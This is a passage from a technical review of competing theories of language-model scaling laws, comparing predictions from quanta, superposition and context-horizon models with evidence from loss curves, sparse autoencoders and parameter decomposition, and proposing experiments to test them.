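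Tokens in books and general web text were learned first, and tokens in code last. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones, as the quanta theory predicts. Tokens that need a longer context were also learned later, and this trend continued steadily beyond 256 tokens of context, as expected under the longer-context theory. The two trends are hard to separate, because a regularity that spans hundreds of tokens is probably also rare.

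Two versions of the quanta theory predict different widths for the drops. In Nam and colleagues' model, a skill learned ten times later should also take ten times as long to learn. In the Domino effect, every skill takes about the same time once its turn comes. Wang and colleagues found drops of similar shape at early and late learning times, and the drops for code were slightly sharper than average. These results fit the Domino effect better.

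Token losses also help predict what a model will be able to do. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast language models' accuracy on 66 tasks from the first fifth of a training run. Its inputs were the language model's earlier accuracies and the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which converts the mean loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

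Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of that gain to the flexible network and the record of earlier accuracies, and only 10%, or about 0.16 points, to the token probabilities. Supplying the mean probability instead of the individual ones gave no benefit over supplying none. If every token improved in step with the average, the individual probabilities would add no information beyond the mean, so the result is modest evidence that some tokens do not. It does not show whether each token improves suddenly.

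### Looking for clusters across seeds

A better test would be to train many models at each of several closely spaced scales, varying only the seed within a scale, and examine the distribution of losses on each token.

| What the prediction depends on | Losses on one token across seeds | Effect of increasing scale |
|---|---|---|
| One discrete skill | Two clusters | More runs fall in the lower cluster, but the clusters stay where they are |
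| A few discrete skills | Several clusters | Runs move from higher clusters to lower ones |
| A smooth process, or many small skills | One cluster | The whole cluster shifts |

The last row does not distinguish the quanta theory from its rivals. The theory's defenders would have to say in advance what share of tokens should form clusters. Otherwise, they could describe any tokens that fail to cluster as highly polygenic.

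With too few seeds, researchers can miss a skill that only some runs learn. If 10% of runs learn a skill at a given size, there is a 35% chance that none of ten runs learns it, but only a 0.02% chance that none of 80 does. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes, which are enough for a start. Researchers could pick out tokens that appear to form clusters in five of the seeds and check them in the other five, which would remove most of the jumps caused by noise and selection.

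If all seeds learn a token at nearly the same scale, two clusters will appear only close to that scale. In that case, one can pool the losses from neighbouring scales and look for a gap that few runs occupy. Some runs will also stop in the middle of a transition. If a transition takes a doubling of training time and the seeds' timings are spread evenly over a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, about 30% of runs stopped at the centre of that range will be partway through the transition. These runs would partly fill the gap, but it should remain visible with enough seeds.

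Parity tasks, copied strings and numbered lists are promising places to look for tokens with clear clusters, but they could be a small part of ordinary text, so researchers should choose tokens at random and weight each one by how much its loss falls with scale. If clustered tokens account for most of the fall in mean loss, discrete learning drives the scaling law. If they account for only a few percent, language models acquire some skills suddenly, but the power law comes from something else.

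## Where power laws bend or break

Theories that predict the same slope for a loss curve often predict different endpoints for the straight line. A wrong endpoint is also harder to explain away than a wrong slope. If a theory has only one free parameter, it can be fitted to match the slope, but then there is nothing left to adjust when the predicted endpoint is wrong. The most useful breaks to test are those an experimenter can move, for instance by giving a model a longer context window.

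### What should end the straight line

In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the data come from a hidden space with M dimensions, and the power law ends when the amount of data, D, or the number of features reaches M. If the network is very large, the labels are exact and α is 0.34, the slope of the reducible loss is already about 0.4 when D is 1% of M and about 0.6 when D is 10% of M, and the loss drops to zero at D = M. With noisy labels, some loss remains beyond that point and shrinks roughly as M/D, the variance-limited law that can appear with any data. Maloney and colleagues think that language models have not yet come near M and suggest estimating it by fitting their formula to larger models. That would be difficult, because a fitted irreducible loss absorbs the term that contains M.

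Superposition ends in a similar way. Liu and colleagues use a mathematical bound on how far apart ν unit vectors can point in m dimensions. The largest squared overlap between them is at least

(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)) ≈ 1/m − 1/ν.

For a network that packs its features as evenly as possible, the exponent in width is therefore 1/(1 − m/ν), where m is the width and ν is the number of features. The exponent is 1.1 when the width is a tenth of the number of features and 2 when it is half, and the interference vanishes when the two are equal. This break depends on width alone, whereas a finite spectrum should also bend the curve for data. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics. One such test would train a network on artificial data with a few hundred known features and increase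 its width past that number.

The one-third law in training time should end too. In the calculation of Liu and colleagues, σ is the scale of a model's logits and σ* the scale it has to reach. Once the outputs are peaked, the loss is proportional to

(1/σ)·(1 − σ/σ*)².

The power law holds only while σ is large but far below σ*, and after that the loss falls faster. For language, the calculation puts the start of the peaked regime at about σ = 4.55 and σ* at 6.87 or more. Since σ grows as τ^(1/3), going from 4.55 to 6.87 takes only 3.4 times as much training, yet Liu and Gore fit the law to Pythia over a more than hundredfold range of training. The predicted range could be wider, because 6.87 is a minimum and assumes normally distributed logits, which real ones may not be. In later work on attention, Liu and colleagues also argue that every softmax inside the model adds its own one-third term,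 so the law lasts as long as any softmax is still sharpening. That makes the end of the law very hard to predict, because a large model can have thousands of attention heads.

In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the power law breaks when the prediction horizon reaches the length T of the context window. The amount of text at which this happens grows as T^(2β), so on TinyStories, doubling the window should move the break to 3.4 times as much text. Models with longer windows did follow the predicted slope more closely, but any theory would predict that a short window eventually limits how far the loss can fall. The factor of 3.4 is specific to this theory, and nobody has measured it.

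The text can also cause a bend. On WikiText, the bend should come once the horizon passes about 32 tokens, where the correlations change slope. For example, if β were 0.5 beyond 32 tokens, α_D would rise from 0.141 to 0.265. The learning curves for longer contexts had barely begun to fall at the largest dataset size.

In Brill's percolation model, the transition from many clusters to a single manifold happens when the data change, not when the network grows. The model also predicts a slow bend near the start of each loss curve, because the loss is a difference between two power laws, one for the number of clusters and one for the detail within them. If their exponents are 0.5 and 0.6, the slope is 0.39 at a hundred examples, 0.45 at ten thousand and 0.48 at a hundred million. Such a curve is easy to mistake for a straight line with a lower exponent.

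### A formula for any number of breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a general formula for curves with breaks:

L(x) = a + b·x^(−c₀) · Π [1 + (x/x_i)^(1/f_i)]^(−c_i·f_i).

Here x is any resource, a is the irreducible loss, and the product (Π) has one factor for each break, at position x_i (d_i in the paper's notation). On log-log axes, the slope of the reducible loss is c₀ well below the first break and c₀ + c₁ beyond it. The constant f_i sets how gradual a break is. The middle 80% of the change in slope happens while x grows by a factor of 81^(f_i), which is 1.6 when f_i is 0.1 and 81 when f_i is 1. An ordinary power law with an irreducible loss has three constants, and each break adds three more.

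Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to results from smaller training sets and used it to predict results from larger ones. It beat four simpler formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. Its advantage was much smaller for the test loss of language models, the quantity that scaling theories are meant to explain. Across five language models, adding an irreducible loss to a plain power law cut the prediction error by a factor of 10 to 22. Allowing a break as well cut the error by another 14% to 42% for four of the models but raised it for the smallest. The loss curves evidently had no strong break over the range tested.

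Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks their formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is not evidence for any particular cause. Predicting unseen results is a better test, but it fails when a break is sharp. Caballero's team trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The error began to fall steeply at about 415 training examples, and the formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included datasets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the fit needed data from 415 examples or more, so running more experiments on smaller datasets would not have revealed the break in advance.

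The formula can test a theory that gives some of its constants in advance. For WikiText, Cagnetta and colleagues' theory gives the slope before the break (0.141) and the context length at which the break should occur (32 tokens). It also gives the slope after the break, once someone measures β beyond that length. Fitting the formula with these constants left free could then produce values that contradict the theory.

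### Breaks in real training runs

The best-known break in language-model training is a small bump early in the loss curve. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced it to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In transformers with two or more layers, these heads formed within a short window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as the models became much better at using tokens far back in the context. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models went through the same transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

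The researchers could move this break by changing what the network had to build, which is much better evidence for its cause than a curve fit. The bump fits the quanta theory well, because copying is a skill useful on so many tokens that learning it shows up in the average loss. It fits a steadily lengthening horizon less well, since an induction head can copy from any distance as soon as it forms. But Cagnetta and colleagues compare fully trained models, and a horizon could grow smoothly with the amount of text even if each model acquired copying suddenly. One bump is also weak evidence about the exponent, which depends on thousands of rarer skills.

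A bump this short is easy to miss. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so a bump at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would fall between steps 1,250 and 2,500. Liu and Gore evaluated each model at only 13 checkpoints over 143,000 steps, and a smooth curve through so few points may not show it.

Other breaks depend on the training setup. Caballero and colleagues fitted published results for translation models whose test loss falls, rises and falls again as the models get wider, a pattern called double descent. In Maloney and colleagues' model, a similar peak appears when the number of features is close to the number of examples, and suitable regularisation removes it. Such a peak is therefore poor evidence about the structure of the data. Small networks trained on artificial data often get stuck on a plateau before the loss drops. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks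 with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) finds that this plateau gets shorter, and can disappear, as the inputs vary by different amounts in more directions. A sudden drop in loss on simple artificial inputs may therefore not occur on realistic ones.

The fits from 2026 contain milder departures, such as the Chinchilla runs with the least data, which Liu and Gore left out. The slope that Cagnetta and colleagues measured on TinyStories also fell, from about 0.19 for the five smallest datasets to about 0.16 for all twelve. The context limit probably didn't cause this, because they fitted the lowest loss at each dataset size among models with context windows of up to 512 tokens, and the horizon was only a few tens of tokens.

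### Exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 against one-third

The decline on TinyStories is relevant to the theories' sharpest numerical disagreement, which is over the value of α_D. Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, while Liu and Gore predict one-third for any text. Halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as much text if α_D is one-third, 42 times if it is 0.185, and 136 times if it is 0.141.

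Liu and Gore propose that the exponent depends on the data early in training and becomes one-third once a model's output probabilities are peaked. This is hard to reconcile with how Cagnetta and colleagues trained their models. They made many passes over each dataset, so their models were not early in training in the usual sense. A model trained on too little text might still have flat output probabilities, but children's stories are so predictable that the probabilities should become peaked sooner on them than on web text.

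The order of the stages is also a problem. A model that reads D tokens once should not do better than a similar model that makes as many passes over the same tokens as are useful. If the best achievable reducible loss falls only as D^(−0.185), a single-pass loss that falls as D^(−1/3) must eventually reach that limit and slow down. The one-third stage would then come before the shallower one, the reverse of what Liu and Gore propose. Their order can last only if the exponent set by the text also rises, for example because correlations weaken more slowly at long distances.

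Another possible explanation is the irreducible loss, which Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract in their fits. In their February paper, Liu and colleagues explain the exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan's group found in the same way. If the true exponent is one-third, a slope of 0.185 in the total loss implies that 45% of the loss is irreducible, and a slope of 0.141 implies 58%. Neither share is implausible. The slope of 0.185 should then fall to about 0.12 with ten times as much text, and the slope observed on TinyStories does at least decline.

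But subtracting a constant would change γ as well as the measured α_D, and the two have to stay consistent. For the longer-context theory to give an α_D of one-third with the measured values of β, γ would have to be about 0.59 for TinyStories and 0.63 for WikiText, instead of 0.325 and 0.265. The best evidence against such high values is the range of 0.27 to 0.38 that Lufkin and colleagues found for books and scientific documents, using a method that cancels the irreducible loss. With γ in that range, α_D reaches one-third only if β is between about 0.4 and 0.57, far below the 0.88 and 0.94 measured at shorter distances. The irreducible loss therefore probably explains only part of the gap, unless γ is much higher for short stories and encyclopedia articles than for books.

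The training recipe can also change the exponent, because Liu and Gore's exponent of one-third applies to D only if training time τ is proportional to D. They note that developers increase the batch size B with D, and the learning rate with √B. If B grows as D^q, then τ grows as D^(1−q/2) and the exponent in D becomes (1 − q/2)/3, which is 0.25 when q = 0.5. A fair comparison needs a constant batch size and the same learning-rate schedule, stretched to the length of each run.

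Part of the question could be settled without training new models. Cagnetta and colleagues' loss curves already contain the numbers needed to estimate γ by Lufkin and colleagues' method, which uses the drop in loss each time the context doubles. A similar method works for the amount of text, because the drop in loss from doubling it, L(D) − L(2D), is proportional to D^(−α_D) whatever the irreducible loss is. Calculating these drops from the existing learning curves would show whether the reducible loss falls with an exponent near 0.185 or near one-third.

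Separating all the explanations would take a new experiment. Researchers could train the same network on two texts with clearly different values of γ/(2β), over at least a thousandfold range of D. At each value of D, they would train one model in a single pass and another for as many passes as help, and record how peaked the outputs are. The table gives the exponent each explanation predicts for the gain from doubling the text, with TinyStories and WikiText as the example.

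| Explanation | Single pass, little text | Single pass, much text | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late stages (Liu and Gore) | Different for each text | One-third for both, once outputs are peaked | The same change, if peaked outputs are the cause |
| Omitted irreducible loss | One-third for both | One-third for both | One-third for both |
| Training steps are the limit at first, then the text | One-third for both | 0.185 and 0.141 | 0.185 and 0.141 throughout |

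When D increases a hundredfold, the gain from doubling D falls by a factor of 4.6 if the exponent is one-third and by 2.3 if it is 0.185. That difference is detectable even if each measured loss has an error of a few thousandths of a nat, provided that the losses stay well above the irreducible loss.

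## Counting learned features and skills as models grow

A loss curve, even for a single token, measures how well a model predicts, not what it has stored. The most direct way to compare the theories is to examine the internals of models of different sizes and check whether the larger ones store more items, rarer items, or the same items with less interference.

### What each theory predicts

Two Pythia models illustrate the predictions. The smallest has 19 million parameters outside the embeddings and represents each token with 512 coordinates. A larger one has 6.4 billion such parameters and uses 4,096 coordinates per token, about 340 times as many parameters and 8 times as many coordinates.

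| Theory | Items in the larger model | Its rarest items | Items that both models hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills | 340 times as many | 2,500 times rarer, if α = 0.34 | No change |
| Features in weak superposition | 8 times as many | Rarer | No change |
| Features in strong superposition | The same number | No change | 8 times less interference |
| Smooth function | The same number of directions | Not applicable | Finer distinctions |

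The figure of 340 follows from assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. If the frequency with which skills are used falls as k^(−1.34), where k is a skill's rank, the last skill on a list 340 times as long is about 2,500 times rarer (340^1.34). The spectral theory also predicts 340 times as many modes.

The prediction for strong superposition holds only up to a limit, because a model of width m can fit about m²/2 feature vectors with small overlaps. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, the more common features had these vectors. For the two Pythia models, m²/2 is about 131,000 and 8.4 million. If language had a million features, the larger model could represent all of them well and the smaller one only about an eighth. A count that grows with model size is therefore compatible with strong superposition, but it should grow no faster than the square of the width,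 which is 64-fold between these two models.

Liu and colleagues measured overlaps in open models using the tokens of a fixed vocabulary as the features. A model has to represent those tokens whatever its size, so these overlaps don't settle the question.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to find a language model's skills without deciding in advance what they were. Their method has four steps.

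1. Run the smallest Pythia model on test text and keep 10,000 tokens on which its loss is below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the correct token a probability above 90%. A token the model cannot predict would reveal nothing about the skills it has.
2. For each token, calculate the gradient of the loss, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The embedding and output parameters are left out.
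3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients. If the model uses the same part of the network for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions.
4. Feed the table of similarities to spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups so that similar items end up together.

They also excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. These tokens are very common, and the method had trouble grouping them.

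With 400 clusters, most contained predictions of a single token, usually for one coherent reason. Some were more abstract, such as one with predictions of the next number in numbered lists and another with predictions of line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. In a model trained on TinyStories, the clusters included predictions of "time" after "Once upon a" and of the quotation mark that opens a character's speech.

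Michaud and colleagues then ranked the clusters by size. The quanta theory predicts that size falls with rank as a power law with slope −(1 + α_N), which is −1.08 for the Pythia models. They measured a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They call this result encouraging but imprecise, and there are several reasons to give it little weight.

The estimated error is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with −1.08 and also with −1.34, the slope that the Chinchilla exponent would require. The method was also inaccurate on the multitask parity data, where it returned a slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4. If the bias were the same in Pythia, the true slope there would be around −1.5.

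The sample of 10,000 tokens is also too small for the ranks they used, because the clusters at those ranks would be so small that they can easily arise by chance. If use frequencies fall with rank k as k^(−1.08), the hundredth quantum would account for only 5 to 12 tokens, depending on how many quanta the model has learned, and the thousandth for at most one.

The slope also has a simpler explanation. Most clusters group predictions of a single token, and token frequencies fall roughly as the inverse of rank whether or not a model learns in quanta. Filtering for confident predictions further distorts these frequencies in a way that depends on what the smallest model predicts well.

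The biggest problem with using gradient clustering to compare model sizes is that the experimenter chooses the number of clusters. Michaud and colleagues had no principled way to choose it, so they drew a curve for each of many choices and measured the slope of the curves' outer edge. Gradient clustering can therefore suggest what some of the skills are, but it can't count them.

### Sparse autoencoders

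Researchers who study the inside of language models more often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If x is the activation vector at one token, the autoencoder computes

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x)·d_i.

Each d_i is a direction in the model's activation space, and f_i(x), which is never negative, measures how strongly feature i is present. The vector b is constant. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, so that only a few are above zero for any token. Some versions instead fix the number of active features. People can then read the passages that activate a feature most and guess what it represents.

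Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The features they found included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and errors in computer code.

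The larger dictionaries contained features for rarer things. For example, common chemical elements had their own features even in smaller dictionaries, while rarer elements had them only in larger dictionaries or not at all. This looks like the pattern the quanta theory predicts, but only the size of the autoencoders changed, because all three were applied to the same language model.

We should expect this pattern for any model with a long list of features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, point out that an autoencoder with F dictionary entries reduces its error most by assigning them to the F most common features. If the frequency of the k-th most common feature falls as k^(−(1+α)), the autoencoder's loss falls as F^(−α). This is the same as the quanta calculation, but applied to the autoencoder instead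 of the language model. The result would hold even if the language model had learned all its features at once.

A missing entry in the dictionary is also poor evidence that the model lacks the feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The size of a dictionary doesn't show how many features it has found either, because some entries are "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. As a result, the largest had 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the dead features may just be rare, since a feature that is active on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not appearing in such a sample.

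### Features that split

A larger dictionary can also contain more features because it divides the same concepts more finely. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with pictures of coloured shapes. Five features can describe three colours and two shapes, with two features active for each picture. A dictionary of six features can instead have one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square", so that only one is active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The number of features rises from five to six even though the model still represents the same colours and shapes.

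Splitting can also distort frequencies. The frequency curve would shift but keep its slope if every feature split into ten equally common pieces, but its slope would change if common features split into more pieces than rare ones. For example, if the true frequencies fall as k^(−1.34) and the number of pieces per feature is proportional to the square root of the feature's frequency, the measured frequencies would fall roughly as k^(−2). Someone who used them to predict the scaling exponent would then get an α_N of about 1 instead of 0.34.

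In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case that splitting is temporary. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and prove that under certain conditions an autoencoder recovers the most common ones first. They then trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had a close match in each of the five larger autoencoders.

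They also found features that disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. In the smallest dictionary, one feature responded to most words beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, its closest counterpart responded to only 24% to 39% of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which now had features of their own. With 131,072 features, the general feature returned alongside the more specific ones and responded to at least 93% of the words in each group. But when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest, this drop disappeared. Comparisons of feature counts therefore have to control the sparsity setting as well as the dictionary size.

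The proof covers very few of the rare features. It guarantees only that a dictionary of size F recovers a number of features proportional to F^(α/(1+α)). With α = 0.34 and 131,072 entries, that is about 20, up to a constant factor. Peng and co-authors acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and their simulations recovered far more. They also found that common features were more likely than rare ones to persist across dictionary sizes. A scaling exponent depends on how frequencies fall among rare features, where autoencoders are least reliable.

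### Features that are curves

Some features may not be single directions. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of the current line of text by moving along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. An autoencoder covers such a curve with a series of features, each active over a range of line lengths, and it is unclear whether to count the curve as one feature or many. The model uses the curve to determine when to break a line, which is one of the skills that gradient clustering had found in the smallest Pythia model, so a skill that looks discrete in a model's behavior may depend on a continuous internal quantity.

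Michaud, Gorton and McGrath worked out what such curves and surfaces, called feature manifolds, would do to a count. An autoencoder trained on points on a circle kept lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more entries, up to several dozen. Suppose that the error on each manifold falls as n^(−β) when the dictionary spends n entries on it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the size F of the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

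F^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.1, a dictionary with ten times as many entries would learn only 6.6 times as many features. In an extreme simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. A dictionary with 100 million entries learned only 3 million features because most entries went to the manifold.

It is unresolved whether real autoencoders behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model's features. When the points on the artificial manifolds also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the problem disappeared. Peng and co-authors suggest that a manifold can arise from a small set of ordinary features that tend to be active together. They recovered curves of dates and colours from such sets, so curved structure does not rule out a list of discrete features.

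### No agreed unit

Even two autoencoders with the same settings can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They conclude that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

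This result is compatible with the 70% persistence that Peng and co-authors found. The 70% figure comes from a small dictionary, whose features are mostly common ones, while a dictionary of 131,000 features contains many rare ones. The autoencoder's architecture also affects stability. Paulo and Belrose found that the version with a penalty was more stable than the version with a fixed number of active features.

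The threshold for calling two features the same also affects the count. Peng and co-authors compared their two embedding models, from different companies, by checking which features were active on the same texts. With 131,072 features per model, they found 11,000 matches at a correlation threshold of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5. They speculate that larger models learn a growing share of one common set of features. This would fit the quanta theory, but their experiments did not vary model size.

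### Dividing up the parameters

An autoencoder lists the features a network represents, but skills in the quanta theory are things the network does. Larger models could represent the same features as smaller ones and still learn more ways to use them. Parameter decomposition comes closer to counting skills because it divides up the network's weights instead of its activations.

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version in early 2025. They look for components, each shaped like the network's full list of parameters. The components must add up to the original parameters, the network must need only a few of them for any one input, and each must involve as little of the network as possible. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a version that is more stable and needs less compute. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, the simplest kind, and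 trains a second network to predict which of them matter for a given input. The method tests these predictions by randomly reducing the supposedly unimportant pieces and checking that the output barely changes.

Decomposing models into components would help test the quanta theory because the share of inputs on which a component matters is almost exactly a use frequency. If researchers could decompose two language models of different sizes, they could compare the number of components and the slope of the frequencies directly with α_N.

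Both papers, however, tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms were known in advance. The method also doesn't settle what counts as one skill, since a skill may need several rank-one pieces in different layers, and someone has to decide which pieces belong together. Because the training rewards explanations with few active components, finding that each prediction depends on only a few would be weak evidence that the network itself is organised that way.

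### Comparing models of different sizes

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct counts of features across models. Its autoencoder learns from whichever layer most affects the prediction of each token, instead of from one fixed layer. It found 433 interpretable features in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 in Llama 3.1 8B.

This is a 32-fold increase for a 16-fold increase in parameters, which is more than even the quanta theory predicts. But the models come from different companies and were trained on different data, and the autoencoder used more active features per token in wider models. The increase could therefore come from the model, the training data or the autoencoder.

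*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) controls these things better but does not count features. It applies one autoencoder design, with 16,384 features and an average of 20 active at a time, to ten language models, including seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Each feature has a learned coefficient for how much it tends to persist from one token to the next. The median coefficient rose from 0.125 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.338 in the largest. The paper suggests that larger models have more capacity to track long contexts and so devote more features to them. This bears on how network size limits the use of distant words, a question the longer-context theory leaves open. The autoencoder's fixed size could also have produced part of the trend. If larger models have more features, the autoencoder captures a smaller share of them, and it may favour those that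 stay active longest.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Two sizes are too few to establish how the number of features grows with model size, and the paper leaves open whether its findings hold at other scales.

### A workable experiment

The Pythia models are a good starting point because they were all trained on the same public text in the same order. Researchers could train autoencoders of one design at the same relative depth in each model. They would vary the dictionary size from a few thousand to several million entries and use several sparsity settings and seeds. They would count a feature only if it appears in different seeds and in every larger dictionary. They would match features between models of different widths by comparing which tokens activate them,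 since the feature directions are not comparable.

For each model, researchers would plot this count against dictionary size. The count for a small model with a limited number of features should plateau, and further dictionary entries should add only fragments and dead features. The count for a larger model should plateau at a higher level if that model has more features. A single dictionary size cannot show this, because all models with more features than the dictionary can hold would give similar counts.

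The hardest problem is that strong superposition can also raise the count. A wider model stores the same features with less interference, which makes them easier for an autoencoder to find. To correct for this, researchers could build artificial activations from a known list of features, represented in 512, 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, and run the same autoencoders on them. If the autoencoders find 20% of the known features at the smallest width and 80% at the largest, better detection alone could explain a fourfold increase in the count for real models.

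Researchers could also run a second check without a dictionary. They could choose a few thousand concepts, such as chemical elements, towns and species, count how often each occurs in the training text, and train a linear classifier to detect each one in each model's activations. In the quanta theory, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a concept falls as N^(−(1+α)), so larger models should add rarer concepts, while detection of those already learned should hardly change. Under strong superposition, detection should improve gradually for all the concepts. Researchers should also train the same classifiers on an untrained network of each size, because many concepts become easier to detect in wider networks even when the features are random.

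An active feature does not necessarily help the prediction, so to measure use frequencies, researchers would also have to remove each feature in turn and record the share of tokens on which the loss rises. A long enough list of features could distinguish a slope of −1.08 from one of −1.34. Between ranks 100 and 100,000, frequencies would fall by a factor of about 1,700 at the first slope and 10,000 at the second. At the steeper slope, the feature at rank 100,000 would be useful about once in 18 million tokens, so observing it a hundred times would take nearly 2 billion tokens. Before looking at the loss curve, the researchers would have to publish the slope, the α_N it implies, and their rule for deciding when two features are the same.
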